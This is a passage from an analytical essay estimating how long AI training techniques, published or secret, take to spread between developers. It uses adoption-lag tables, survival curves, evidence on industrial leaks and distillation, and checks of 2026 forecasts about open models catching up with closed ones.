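Only the oldest 30 techniques could have had a lag of 12 months by then, and 10 of them did, so a third of all lags are 12 months. The two older groups could both have had lags of 6 months. Together they have 40 lags of 6 months or less, and 20 of these are exactly 6 months. Lags of 6 months are therefore half of the remaining two thirds, or another third. Lags of 2 months make up the rest, so the mean is again 6.7 months.

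The correction can't recover lags longer than the oldest technique has been public, or estimate how many techniques will never find an adopter. Seaman and colleagues point out that the data would look the same whether the list held nearly all of the cases or one in a thousand. The method also assumes that lags don't depend on when the technique came out, so testing for a trend would require applying it to each period separately, and each period would need enough old techniques to estimate the long lags.

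Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the date of their first event where possible, which here is publication, and then correcting for truncation. They warn against also correcting for dynamical bias, because doing both can overcorrect and make delays seem too long. Fifteen techniques are too few for most of these methods, but a simpler comparison also removes the effect of truncation by counting only adoptions within the same length of time after each technique's publication.

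### The fifteen techniques with equal follow-up

DeepSeek published mHC, the table's last technique from 2025, in December of that year. Eleven full calendar months had passed by early December 2026, so the techniques from 2023 to 2025 can all be compared over eleven months at most.

| Year published | Techniques | Median first-adopter lag, all | Median first-adopter lag, up to 11 months | Median later-adopter lag, all | Median later-adopter lag, up to 11 months |
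|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 (2 of 2 lags) | 18.5 | 5 (1 of 4) |
| 2024 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 (6 of 7) | 14 | 8 (3 of 7) |
| 2025 | 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 (4 of 4) | 11 | 10 (5 of 7) |
| 2026 | 2 | 6 | Too early | 7 | Too early |

The fall in later-adopter lags disappears when all techniques are followed for the same length of time. The techniques from 2023 and 2024 had been out long enough to be adopted after 14, 21 and 27 months, but the newer ones had not. If we count only adoptions within the first eleven months, the median lag rises from 5 months to 8 and then 10, though the 5-month figure comes from a single adoption.

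First-adopter lags show no fall between 2024 and 2025 even before the adjustment, and after it the 2025 lags are slightly longer. Among lags of up to eleven months, the mean is 5.3 months for 2024 and 7.25 for 2025. This difference could easily be chance. If the ten lags were shuffled at random between the two years, the 2025 mean would be higher by at least this much about one time in six. The dates are also accurate only to the month, so any single lag could be off by almost a month in either direction.

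The table can't show whether techniques spread faster in 2026. Its two techniques from that year had first-adopter lags of five and seven months, but they are on the list only because someone adopted them quickly. Raschka's catalogue contains two more possible cases. In March 2026, NVIDIA released a model with latent experts, which process a compressed version of each token, and Moonshot used a version of the idea in Kimi K3 in July. In January, Meituan released a model with large lookup tables for short sequences of tokens, and Alibaba released one with similar tables in August. These lags are four and seven months, or longer if the techniques were public before the models. Adding them leaves the 2026 median at six months, but they too count as cases only because someone adopted the techniques quickly.

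The lags do count against the idea that first adoption has become twice as fast. If the median had halved from seven months to three and a half, each technique would have an even chance of being adopted within three and a half months. None of the four techniques from 2025 was adopted that quickly, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The two from 2026 also took longer, which lowers the probability for all six to one in 64, even though truncation favours short lags. This evidence would be weaker if small laboratories had used some of the techniques earlier without anyone noticing. It is also compatible with a smaller fall in the median, such as a quarter.

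The one sign of faster spread is that the four techniques from 2025 had as many recorded adoptions in their first eleven months as the seven from 2024. Both groups had nine, which is 2.25 per technique for 2025 and 1.3 for 2024. An increase in the number of developers could explain this even if none of them adopted techniques faster. The table also doesn't list every later adopter, so the difference might also reflect which ones it includes.

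A firmer answer would need many more cases. If first-adopter lags vary as much as those in the table, a standard test would need roughly 13 techniques from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the lag, and more than 70 from each year to have the same chance of detecting a 25% fall.

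## Do lags for published techniques carry over to secret ones?

In the fifteen cases counted earlier, a published technique took a median of seven months to reach its first outside adopter. That figure doesn't include the time a rival's engineers would need to notice that a secret method exists and work out what it is, because publication gives them that information. The omission matters because forecasters would most like to apply the figure to secret methods, which are the most likely to give a leading developer a lasting lead.

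Adding the time for those two steps may overestimate the lag, because developers don't treat every method with the same urgency. Much of the lag for a published technique is the wait for a training run that can include it. A developer that sees a rival pull ahead may start a run at once. That may partly explain why developers matched the secret methods in the earlier table after only four to five months, although the table also leaves out the methods nobody matched.

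### What followers learn without a paper

When a developer shows an impressive result, its rivals learn that the result is possible, so they put more people and computing power into reproducing it. Epoch AI describes this as a "four minute mile" effect, after the runners who broke four minutes soon after Roger Bannister first did.

Suppose a follower's engineers can think of twelve ways in which a rival might have got its result. One of them is right, and each takes three weeks to test. If the engineers test them one at a time in random order, they find the right one after 19.5 weeks on average. If a remark at a conference rules out eight of the wrong ones, the average falls to 7.5 weeks. If the engineers had never seen the rival's result, they wouldn't know that any of the twelve worked, and might not risk the 36 weeks it could take to test them all.

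Such remarks seem to be common. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a May 2026 essay from the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck reports getting "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), lists 44 ways outsiders might obtain a developer's methods, based on consultations with 20 experts. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give away too much in casual conversation or conference talks.

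Engineers at competing firms sometimes share secrets on purpose. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), von Hippel interviewed managers at ten American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. All ten firms routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Von Hippel added an eleventh firm because others had named it as an exception, and it did not trade know-how.

Von Hippel explains the trading with a model of two firms, each with one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A piece is worth *R* to a firm if both have it, and *R* + Δ*R* if the firm has it to itself. If they trade, each ends up with two shared pieces, worth 2*R* in total; if they don't, each keeps one exclusive piece, worth *R* + Δ*R*. Trading therefore leaves both better off only when *R* is greater than Δ*R*, that is, when exclusivity adds less to a piece's value than the piece is worth when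 shared. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel's students that they exchanged most know-how freely, but stopped when a big government contract was coming up and resumed after the award.

By this logic, AI engineers will share small training tricks much sooner than breakthroughs, which are valuable mostly because no one else has them. A forecaster who hears a lot of gossip about tricks shouldn't assume that breakthroughs are circulating too. Even a minor secret can last, as when one minimill earned an extra $140 a ton for several years on a shape that only it could roll, until its production staff apparently explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting.

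### How far ahead are insiders?

Buck's essay also estimates the value of inside information. Buck guesses that joining a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and seeing its private information would be as useful to a well-connected safety researcher as learning today everything they would otherwise know in 2.5 months. Buck says that the company staff asked about this gave a similar median.

Buck's estimate of about two and a half months reflects how useful inside information is for making AI go well, so it shouldn't be read as the time secrets take to get out and added to the lag for published techniques. Buck considers algorithms and architecture the least important kind of inside information for that purpose. The estimate could therefore be low because these secrets matter little to safety researchers, even if they stay secret for years. It also assumes an outsider who hears industry rumours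 and regularly talks to staff at the leading companies. Engineers at a distant rival may hear much less.

Some of the secrets Buck cites lasted far longer than 2.5 months. OpenAI had an early version of the method behind o1, known as Q*, at least ten months before it released o1-preview. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought. If that's true, one of the most valuable methods of the period didn't spread through rumours. In another case, secrecy gave nobody much of a lead. Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them.

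In Situational Awareness (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, although probably only dozens at any one laboratory needed the details of a given breakthrough. He expected that if the laboratories protected their secrets, their advantage would be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and open models would fall well behind.

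That period ended in 2026, with open models still only about two to ten months behind. Aschenbrenner would expect a gap this short if the secrets had leaked, but it doesn't show whether he was right, because followers could also have worked out the methods themselves or caught up by training on the leaders' outputs. Leaks aren't inevitable. Aschenbrenner points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though people told him that an hour's conversation could pass on enough to wipe out a firm's advantage.

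### How much of the frontier is secret?

If most of a leading model's performance comes from something other than secret methods, followers can do without them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted an equation to each model's score *y* on MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test mentioned earlier, after correcting for lucky guesses:

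ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀(*C*) + period + developer + remainder

*C* is the amount of computation used in training. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term is the "secret sauce", meaning whatever lets one developer get better scores than others from the same computation. The remainder is specific to each model.

The equation can express a developer's advantage as extra computing power. Multiplying computation by 10 adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, so a developer term of *e* has the same effect as multiplying computation by 10^(*e*/0.79). DeepSeek's term is 0.28, equivalent to using 2.3 times as much computation as a small developer, and Microsoft's is 1.41, equivalent to using about 60 times as much.

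At the frontier, these advantages were small compared with the growth in computation. The computation used for the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to computation. The share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start of the period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model at the end.

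These results suggest that a follower with enough chips could get most of a leader's performance without knowing its secrets, which is a reason to expect short lags in capability. But they are also a reason to expect long lags for developers short of chips, which could know every secret and still be unable to match the leader.

The study provides less evidence about the secrets of the leading closed developers than its headline figure suggests. OpenAI's developer term is 0.81, with a standard error of 0.69. That estimate would make its methods worth about ten times the computation of a small developer, but the 95% interval runs from about a fifth to 550 times. The data apparently contain very few OpenAI models, and outsiders can only estimate how much computation those models took.

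Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the computation these models use while answering. When they included those models, computation was still the largest factor but explained less of the progress at the frontier. Reasoning is the kind of secret method a forecaster would ask about. In their equation, the whole benefit of a larger training run also counts as an effect of computation, even if the developer needed a secret technique to keep that run stable.

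Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The computation that major developers needed to reach a low score of 15% fell 50-fold, and developers' own secret methods contributed about as much as shared progress. Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume, because part of the efficiency gain stays with individual developers.

### Knowing a method and being able to use it

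Most open developers have far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Better algorithms can make up for some of this gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the computing power would need about 27 months of progress to train a model that performs as well.

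The measured gap of two to ten months is much shorter, partly because total spending exaggerates the difference. Epoch AI finds that open and Chinese developers are less far behind in the computation used to train their models than in total spending. Laboratories spend most of their computing budget on experiments, and a shortage of computing power for experiments is likely to be what most holds back a follower copying a secret method.

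In the example with twelve guesses, a laboratory with enough chips to test four at once would find the right one after 6 weeks on average, while a laboratory that has to test them one at a time would take 19.5 weeks. A published technique leaves only one design to test, so having fewer chips causes much less delay. A chip shortage should therefore lengthen lags more for secret methods than for published ones, and a forecaster can't correct for this by adding the same number of months for every developer.

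MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't removed the need for experiments. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research by 10%. It considers this effect far too small to make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

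Even with a full description of a method, engineers may have to find out for themselves how to make it work, as Zhipu's did with multi-head latent attention. Someone copying a secret method has to solve such problems without knowing whether they have guessed the method wrong or only chosen a wrong setting. This practical knowledge is also harder to steal, because much of it exists only in the inventor's code and in the heads of the people who wrote it.

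How hard a secret is to obtain depends partly on the method itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask how large and complex the method is, how many employees need to know it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can detect it in the finished product. A prompt format takes a few sentences to explain, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Outsiders can easily notice the idea of a reasoning model, but they may be unable to detect a subtle training trick.

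A method's value doesn't predict how well it can be kept secret. Attention is among the most valuable methods in the field, but it is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some methods to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon someone else discovers them and how soon better methods replace them. This is their judgement, and they don't estimate how common each kind is. They also note that a stolen training recipe is of little use without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out.

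### Distillation copies results without the method

Distillation lets a follower raise its scores without learning the secret technique. Epoch AI looked at versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. These needed several times less pre-training computation than ordinary models to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and at least a hundred times less on MATH, a set of competition problems.

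The wide difference between the two tests suggests that the saving is largest on the skills that the training examples cover. Broader evidence suggests a smaller saving. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods that contributed to this result. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation gives a several-fold saving across a wide range of skills, probably less than the tenfold shortage that many followers face.

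Distillation takes little data. There were about 800,000 R1 examples, totaling about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its model Claude, and MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with it. If those exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, they would total at least 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as the R1 examples.

Small models can't learn everything from a larger model through distillation. The smallest Qwen model distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH against R1's 97.3%, but only 28.9% on AIME against R1's 79.8%. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse than the full versions on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. A model usually also has to learn from its own trial and error to reason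 well across many kinds of task, so a follower probably still needs to do its own reinforcement learning.

For these reasons, a matched score is weak evidence that a developer has replicated a technique. Buck similarly argues that developers of open models in general probably relied heavily on distillation, so the capability gap understates how far behind their algorithms are. A follower could stay two months behind on benchmarks for years without learning how the leader trains its models. If the leader then stopped offering its best models to outsiders, the follower would have to work out the methods itself, and its lag could suddenly become much longer.

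Distillation can stand in for a secret method only to the extent that the method shows up in the model's answers. Another model can learn to imitate a way of reasoning from those answers, but a cheaper attention design or a more efficient optimiser lowers the developer's costs without leaving anything in the text to imitate. Distillation also can't start until outsiders have access to the model, so it doesn't shorten the hold-back time.

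### Leaks and imitation in older industries

Economists have measured how quickly industrial secrets spread, although mostly for physical products. Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). He found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and about the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. Von Hippel suggests that firms may have deliberately traded much of this information. If so, the figures would mainly describe secrets that firms didn't mind sharing, and the important ones may have taken longer to leak.

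The ratio of an imitator's development time to the innovator's is more useful than the lag itself, because it doesn't depend on how fast the whole industry moves. A one-year lag was short for firms that needed several years to develop a product, but it is long in AI, where developers have matched some secret methods within five months of first seeing the results.

*Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises a 1981 study that compared imitation with original development for 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product took 70% as long as developing the original and cost 65% as much. By that ratio, a method that took one laboratory ten months to develop would take an imitator seven. But the study measures time from when the imitator begins its research, so a forecaster has to add the time the imitator takes to notice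 the method and decide to copy it.

Imitation times and costs also varied widely. For about half of the products, imitation took either less than 40% as long as the original development or longer. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development. In many of those cases, the innovator was ahead in know-how that its patents didn't reveal and that outsiders couldn't easily get. Fourteen of the 48 products had not yet been imitated, so the study relied on the innovators' own estimates for them.

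The study also allows a small comparison of publication and secrecy, because a patent forces a firm to disclose how its product works. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation quicker and cheaper, because the innovator had kept the essential information secret. But secrecy protected a product only when examining it didn't reveal how to make it. An imitator could often have worked out a new drug's composition quickly and at little cost, even without a patent.

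*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* compares how quickly scientific findings and technology spread, using the same companies and method for both. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology, or 45% longer. If secrecy lengthened AI lags by the same proportion, a seven-month lag would become about ten months. This is only a rough guide, because companies also publish some of their technology, and science and technology differ in more than how openly firms share them.

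Lags also seem to depend on whether the invention is a product or a process for making one. Davison measured how long it took another firm to cite a patent or use its new content, and found that product patents were cited sooner than process patents. The difference was smaller and less certain when Davison compared the patents' wording instead of their citations. The difference still fits the idea that outsiders learn more slowly about methods that a firm uses only internally, as is the case for most training techniques.

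*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) examines 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average time before competitors began to enter the market fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. It halved about every 23 years, which doesn't support the idea that lags in AI should halve every year or two. As with first-adopter lags, part of the fall may have occurred because there were more potential entrants.

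### How much to add

None of these sources measures how much secrecy lengthens lags in AI, so any figure is a judgement based on a few cases. The table starts from the seven-month median for published techniques and counts from the day a developer first shows a model or result that depends on the secret method. Eleven months, the median for later adopters, would be a better starting point for a particular developer rather than whichever is quickest.

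| Kind of secret method | Example | Months to add | Median lag to first replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in what the model does, and cheap to test | Training a model to reason at length | 0 to 3 | 7 to 10 months |
| Invisible from outside, but short enough to explain in conversation | A change to the optimiser, or a better way of selecting data | 3 to 12 | 10 to 19 months |
| Dependent on complex software or very large training runs | Splitting one training run across many thousands of chips | 12 or more, for a follower with far less computing power | 19 months or more |

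For visible methods, the lower figure is zero because the known matches took less time than the published techniques did. The upper figure allows for the secret methods that nobody matched, and the comparison of science and technology would suggest it too. The upper figure is also close to Buck's 2.5 months, but that estimate is about something else and adds little support.

The estimate for methods that outsiders can't see is at least those three months, and up to a year if details leak out as slowly as they did in Mansfield's industries. This range is the least certain of the three, because outsiders may never know the method exists. For the last kind, the closest precedent is GPT-3. Meta took 23 months to copy it, 16 more than the median for published techniques, and most of that time passed before its project began. A rival with as much computing power as the inventor could be much quicker.

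Secrecy both delays replication and widens the range of likely delays. The imitation study found that imitators took less than half as long as the innovator on some products and longer than the innovator on others, and it is hard to tell in advance which will be true of a new AI method. A forecaster should therefore leave a substantial chance that replication takes more than two years or never happens, especially for methods that outsiders can't see. For predicting only when a rival will reach the same score, the capability gap is a better starting point than any figure in the table, because the rival may get there through distillation without the method.

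## How would one forecast the next replication, and how have such forecasts done?

Suppose that in December 2026 a leading developer shows a model trained with a new method and keeps the method secret, but outsiders can tell roughly what is new from the model's answers, as they could with o1. To estimate how likely another developer is to reproduce the method within three, six or twelve months, a forecaster can start from the lags of past techniques. If the question is only when a rival will reach the same score, the forecaster can instead divide the rival's distance from that score by its rate of progress. Several people published forecasts of this second kind in 2026, and some can now be checked.

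### Choosing the event and the cases

The chance that "another developer" will adopt a method by a given date depends heavily on whether the phrase means the fastest follower or one particular company. Six outside developers have known adoption dates for DeepSeek Sparse Attention, and eight other well-known developers still hadn't used it by December 2026. Of these fourteen, one had shipped it within six months and three within twelve. A forecast that at least one developer would adopt it within six months would have been right, but the same forecast about one of the fourteen picked at random would have had only a 7% chance of being right. Including the small laboratories that never adopted it would lower that figure.

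The forecaster then needs a reference class. For a new training method, the closest cases are the three training methods in the adoption table, which were first adopted after 2, 7 and 8 months. Three cases are too few to estimate a probability, so the calculation below uses all fifteen techniques, although most of them are attention designs.

The table includes only techniques that found an adopter, which all fifteen did. The forecaster also has to add techniques that nobody has adopted yet, as censored cases, but must assume how many there are because no full list exists. This example assumes five, which have been public for 4, 8, 12, 18 and 24 months.

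### The survival curve

A survival curve gives the probability *S*(*t*) that a technique still has no outside adopter *t* months after publication. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, estimates it one month at a time. Take each month *i* in which at least one technique found its first adopter. Let *n*ᵢ be the number of techniques that had been public that long and were still unadopted, and *d*ᵢ the number that found an adopter in that month. Then

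*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ), multiplied over all such months up to *t*.

| Months since publication | Still unadopted (*n*) | First adoptions (*d*) | Fraction left | *S*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 17/20 | 85% |
| 4 | 17 | 1 | 16/17 | 80% |
| 5 | 15 | 2 | 13/15 | 69% |
| 7 | 13 | 4 | 9/13 | 48% |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 37% |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 | 25% |
| 19 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 12% |

A censored technique counts towards *n* for as long as it has been public and then drops out. After month 4, *n* falls from 17 to 15 because one technique found an adopter in that month and another was censored.

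The chance of adoption by month *t* is 1 − *S*(*t*), which gives 15% within three months, 31% within six and 75% within twelve. Without the five censored cases, the figures would be 20%, 40% and 93%. With fifteen censored cases, three of each age, they would be 10%, 21% and 53%. The twelve-month forecast therefore depends heavily on the number of censored cases, which nobody has counted.

Even if the assumption of five is right, twenty cases leave a lot to chance. Greenwood's formula gives the standard error of the curve:

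SE = *S*(*t*) × √( Σ *d*ᵢ / (*n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)) )

At six months, the square root is 0.151 and the standard error is about 10 percentage points. With an interval that stays between 0% and 100%, the 95% range for adoption is 5% to 40% within three months, 15% to 56% within six, and 54% to 92% within twelve.

The method can be tested as of an earlier date, when some of the techniques in the table had not yet been adopted. By the end of December 2025, eight of twelve techniques had been adopted and four had not: Hyper-Connections after 15 months, gated attention after 7, DeepSeek Sparse Attention after 3 and Kimi Delta Attention after 2. A curve estimated from these twelve cases gives a 36% chance of adoption within six months, with a 95% range of 15% to 70%, and a median lag of seven months. The next three techniques in the table, mHC, IndexCache and heavily compressed attention, took 7, 5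 and 7 months to be adopted.

The forecast looks good partly because of hindsight. The four techniques not yet adopted at the time, and the three that followed, are in the table only because someone adopted them later. A forecaster working in December 2025 would also have had to include techniques that never spread, and so would have predicted longer lags.

### Allowing for secrecy, chips and the months already passed

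Write *F*(*t*) for the chance of adoption by month *t*, or 1 − *S*(*t*). If secrecy adds *s* months and a shortage of chips makes the rest of the work take *k* times as long, the chance becomes

*F*((*t* − *s*)/*k*).

The previous section put *s* between 0 and 3 months for a method that is visible in the model's behavior. Nobody knows which value is right, so the table below averages the results for 0, 1, 2 and 3 months. For a method that outsiders can't see, it averages the results for every whole number of months from 3 to 12.

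| Method and followers | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published technique | 15% | 31% | 75% |
| Secret, but visible in what the model does | 8% | 24% | 75% |
| The same, with every follower short of chips (*k* = 1.5) | 4% | 16% | 44% |
| Secret and invisible from outside | 0% | 3% | 30% |

The value of 1.5 for *k* is only an illustration, and it should apply only when every likely follower is short of chips. If the question is whether anyone will replicate the method, other leading laboratories count too, and they have plenty of chips.

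Some of these figures are artefacts of a small sample. Secrecy seems to make no difference at twelve months because no lag in the adoption table falls between 9 and 19 months, so the curve is flat there and a three-month shift doesn't change the figure. With more cases, the figure for the secret method would probably be a little below 75%. The 0% in the last row shouldn't be taken literally either, because another laboratory may already have been working on the same idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, announced their olympiad results two days apart.

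Now suppose that four months have passed and nobody has matched the visible secret method. The chance of a match by month *u* is now

1 − *S*(*u*)/*S*(4),

where *S* is the curve adjusted for secrecy. *S*(4) is 87.5% and *S*(12) is 24.9%, so the chance of a match by month twelve is 72%, down slightly from 75%. The chance of a match in the next three months is 24%, three times the 8% for the first three. Four months without a match is therefore little reason to think that the method will stay exclusive, since most past techniques took longer than that too. By month ten, nearly all of the lags in the table had ended, and a method still unmatched then would be a more unusual case.

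### The trend method

The other approach forecasts when a follower will reach a given score, regardless of the methods it uses. It divides the points the follower still lacks by the points it gains per year, which gives the forward-looking gap *d*/*b* defined earlier.

scaling01's analysis of Kimi K3, introduced earlier, is a detailed example. The target was the score of Claude Mythos Preview on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic had published a score only on its own version of the index, which scaling01 converted to about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. For Kimi K3, a preliminary calculation from individual benchmarks gave 155.5. Moonshot's models had been improving by 13.8 points a year. Dividing the 5.5 points that remained by 13.8 gives 0.4 years, or just under five months, which from K3's release on 16 July leads to about 8 December 2026.

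scaling01 extended a line fitted to all of Moonshot's models, instead of starting from K3's own score, and got 23 December. The 90% interval ran from 7 November to 22 February 2027. Zhipu was gaining faster, at 16.2 points a year, and its line reached 161 on 31 December. The line for the best Chinese model at each date didn't get there until 7 March 2027. Counted from Mythos Preview's launch in April, the three dates are the 8.6 to 11 months mentioned earlier.

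Small errors in the scores change the forecast date a lot. Before the benchmark results came in, scaling01 estimated K3's score at 158.3, based on another index. From that score, Moonshot would have needed only 2.3 months to reach 161. Uncertainty about the target matters even more. Moonshot's date moves to September 2026 if Mythos Preview's true score is 158, and to April 2027 if it is 166. The analysis gives the Chinese trend a 90% range of 28 December to 18 June, but that range assumes a target of exactly 161, so the real uncertainty is wider.

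The method also assumes that progress is fairly smooth. K3 gave some support for this, since its preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line even though its benchmark results had made it look like a leap (thezvi, *On Kimi K3*). Kimi K3.1 Pro fits the assumption less well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3's base model with much more computation spent on the later stages of training. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports independent scores of 13% for K3 and 67% for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of multi-step work at a computer's command line. The gains were much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam (47% to 52%) and CritPt, a physics test (23% to 25%). No single rate of progress describes all three changes, so the forecast date for K3.1 Pro's level would have depended on which test the forecaster followed.

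### A gap that was due to close on 3 December

A bolder kind of forecast extrapolates the gap between open and closed models. In *Prediction*, a June 2026 post for the AI company Doubleword, Dborin (2026) measured this gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. The gap had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. A straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026, predicting that an open model would match the best closed one by then.

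On that day, Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind. This doesn't strictly settle the forecast, because Raschka used the related Progress Index, but the gap was also still open on the Intelligence Index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index in early December.

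Someone who checked the forecast six weeks earlier, in October, might have called it nearly right. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index. Willison noted that this was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Developers of closed models then released better ones, including Claude Fable 5.2, and the gap grew from 3 points to 11 or 12.

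The scale also changed. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index in mid-2026, according to FutureSearch (2026), but its successor, Fable 5.1, scored only 53 in October, probably because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests, as it does with each new version of the index. A forecast on this index should specify which version will be used to resolve it.

Dborin didn't rely on the straight line and offered the date partly as a joke. The same post repeats the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, where the average gap stayed flat at just under five months. On coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most other tests the gap had grown moderately. A forecaster who ignored the straight line and predicted a five-month gap for 3 December would have been about two months too high, while the line itself was three months too low. Epoch AI's average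 of four months would have been about one month too high. No evidence from that day favours the straight line, though the averages come from different tests and one date is a weak basis for ranking methods.

### When would an open model match Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to only a few organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. People immediately began to predict when a downloadable model would match it. That question needs separate answers for hacking and general ability, because open models caught up on the two at different times.

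In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published that week, Lambert wrote that a capability that exists inside a closed lab takes 6 to 18 months to reproduce in the open. He expected open models to fall further behind overall but stay fairly close in narrow coding domains, because developers can learn much of coding from public data. On hacking, he was least sure how much expert knowledge Anthropic had put into Mythos Preview and how dangerous the model would prove.

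A countdown website made a more precise forecast the same month. Citizen Hacker's *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* gave an 85% probability that downloadable models would match Mythos Preview before the end of 2026. They would have to reach its scores on three tests:

- 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions;
- 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering;
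- 83.1% on CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known security flaws.

The site fitted growth curves to the best score so far on each test and repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data. It used the share of resamples that crossed the threshold by 31 December as the probability for that test, then multiplied the three probabilities together. For the product to be 85%, each probability must be at least 85%, or about 95% if all three are equal.

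That is very confident for curves with so little data. The site's own description of its method, by Citizen Hacker, gives only five or six points for each curve. Six points allow only 462 distinct resamples and five allow 126, so most of the thousand are repeats. Resampling also can't show that the chosen type of curve is wrong, because every resample uses the same type.

A bigger problem is that the curves track the best model without special access restrictions, which includes closed models that anyone can pay to use, while the headline is about models that anyone can download. In April, the best of these closed models was 0.2 points behind Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond, and the best open model was 6.1 points behind. By the site's figures, open models were closing that gap at about 2 points a quarter. At that rate, they would match Mythos Preview in about nine months, in January 2027,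 which is after the deadline.

By July, analysts had also forecast a longer lag. When Kimi K3 came out, Fortune (2026) reported that analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. Fable 5 is a useful stand-in for Mythos Preview's general ability because it scores 160 on the ECI, and Mythos Preview scores an estimated 161.

#### Hacking

An open model came close to Mythos Preview on hacking within five months. According to Axios, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym in August. That score is above the countdown's threshold. Zhipu released the weights around 28 August, after two weeks of safety tests and about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues had predicted that models like Mythos Preview would spread, and in September they wrote for Anthropic that such models "have now arrived".

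The lag was 4.7 months from the announcement, shorter than Lambert's minimum of six. But his range starts when the capability exists inside the laboratory. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, so the lag by that measure was at least 6.1 months, just inside his range. Lambert was right that open models would stay closer on coding skills than in general. He had also treated size as an obstacle, guessing that Mythos Preview might have several trillion parameters. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion. In October, after a wave of serious security flaws came to light, Lambert returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*.

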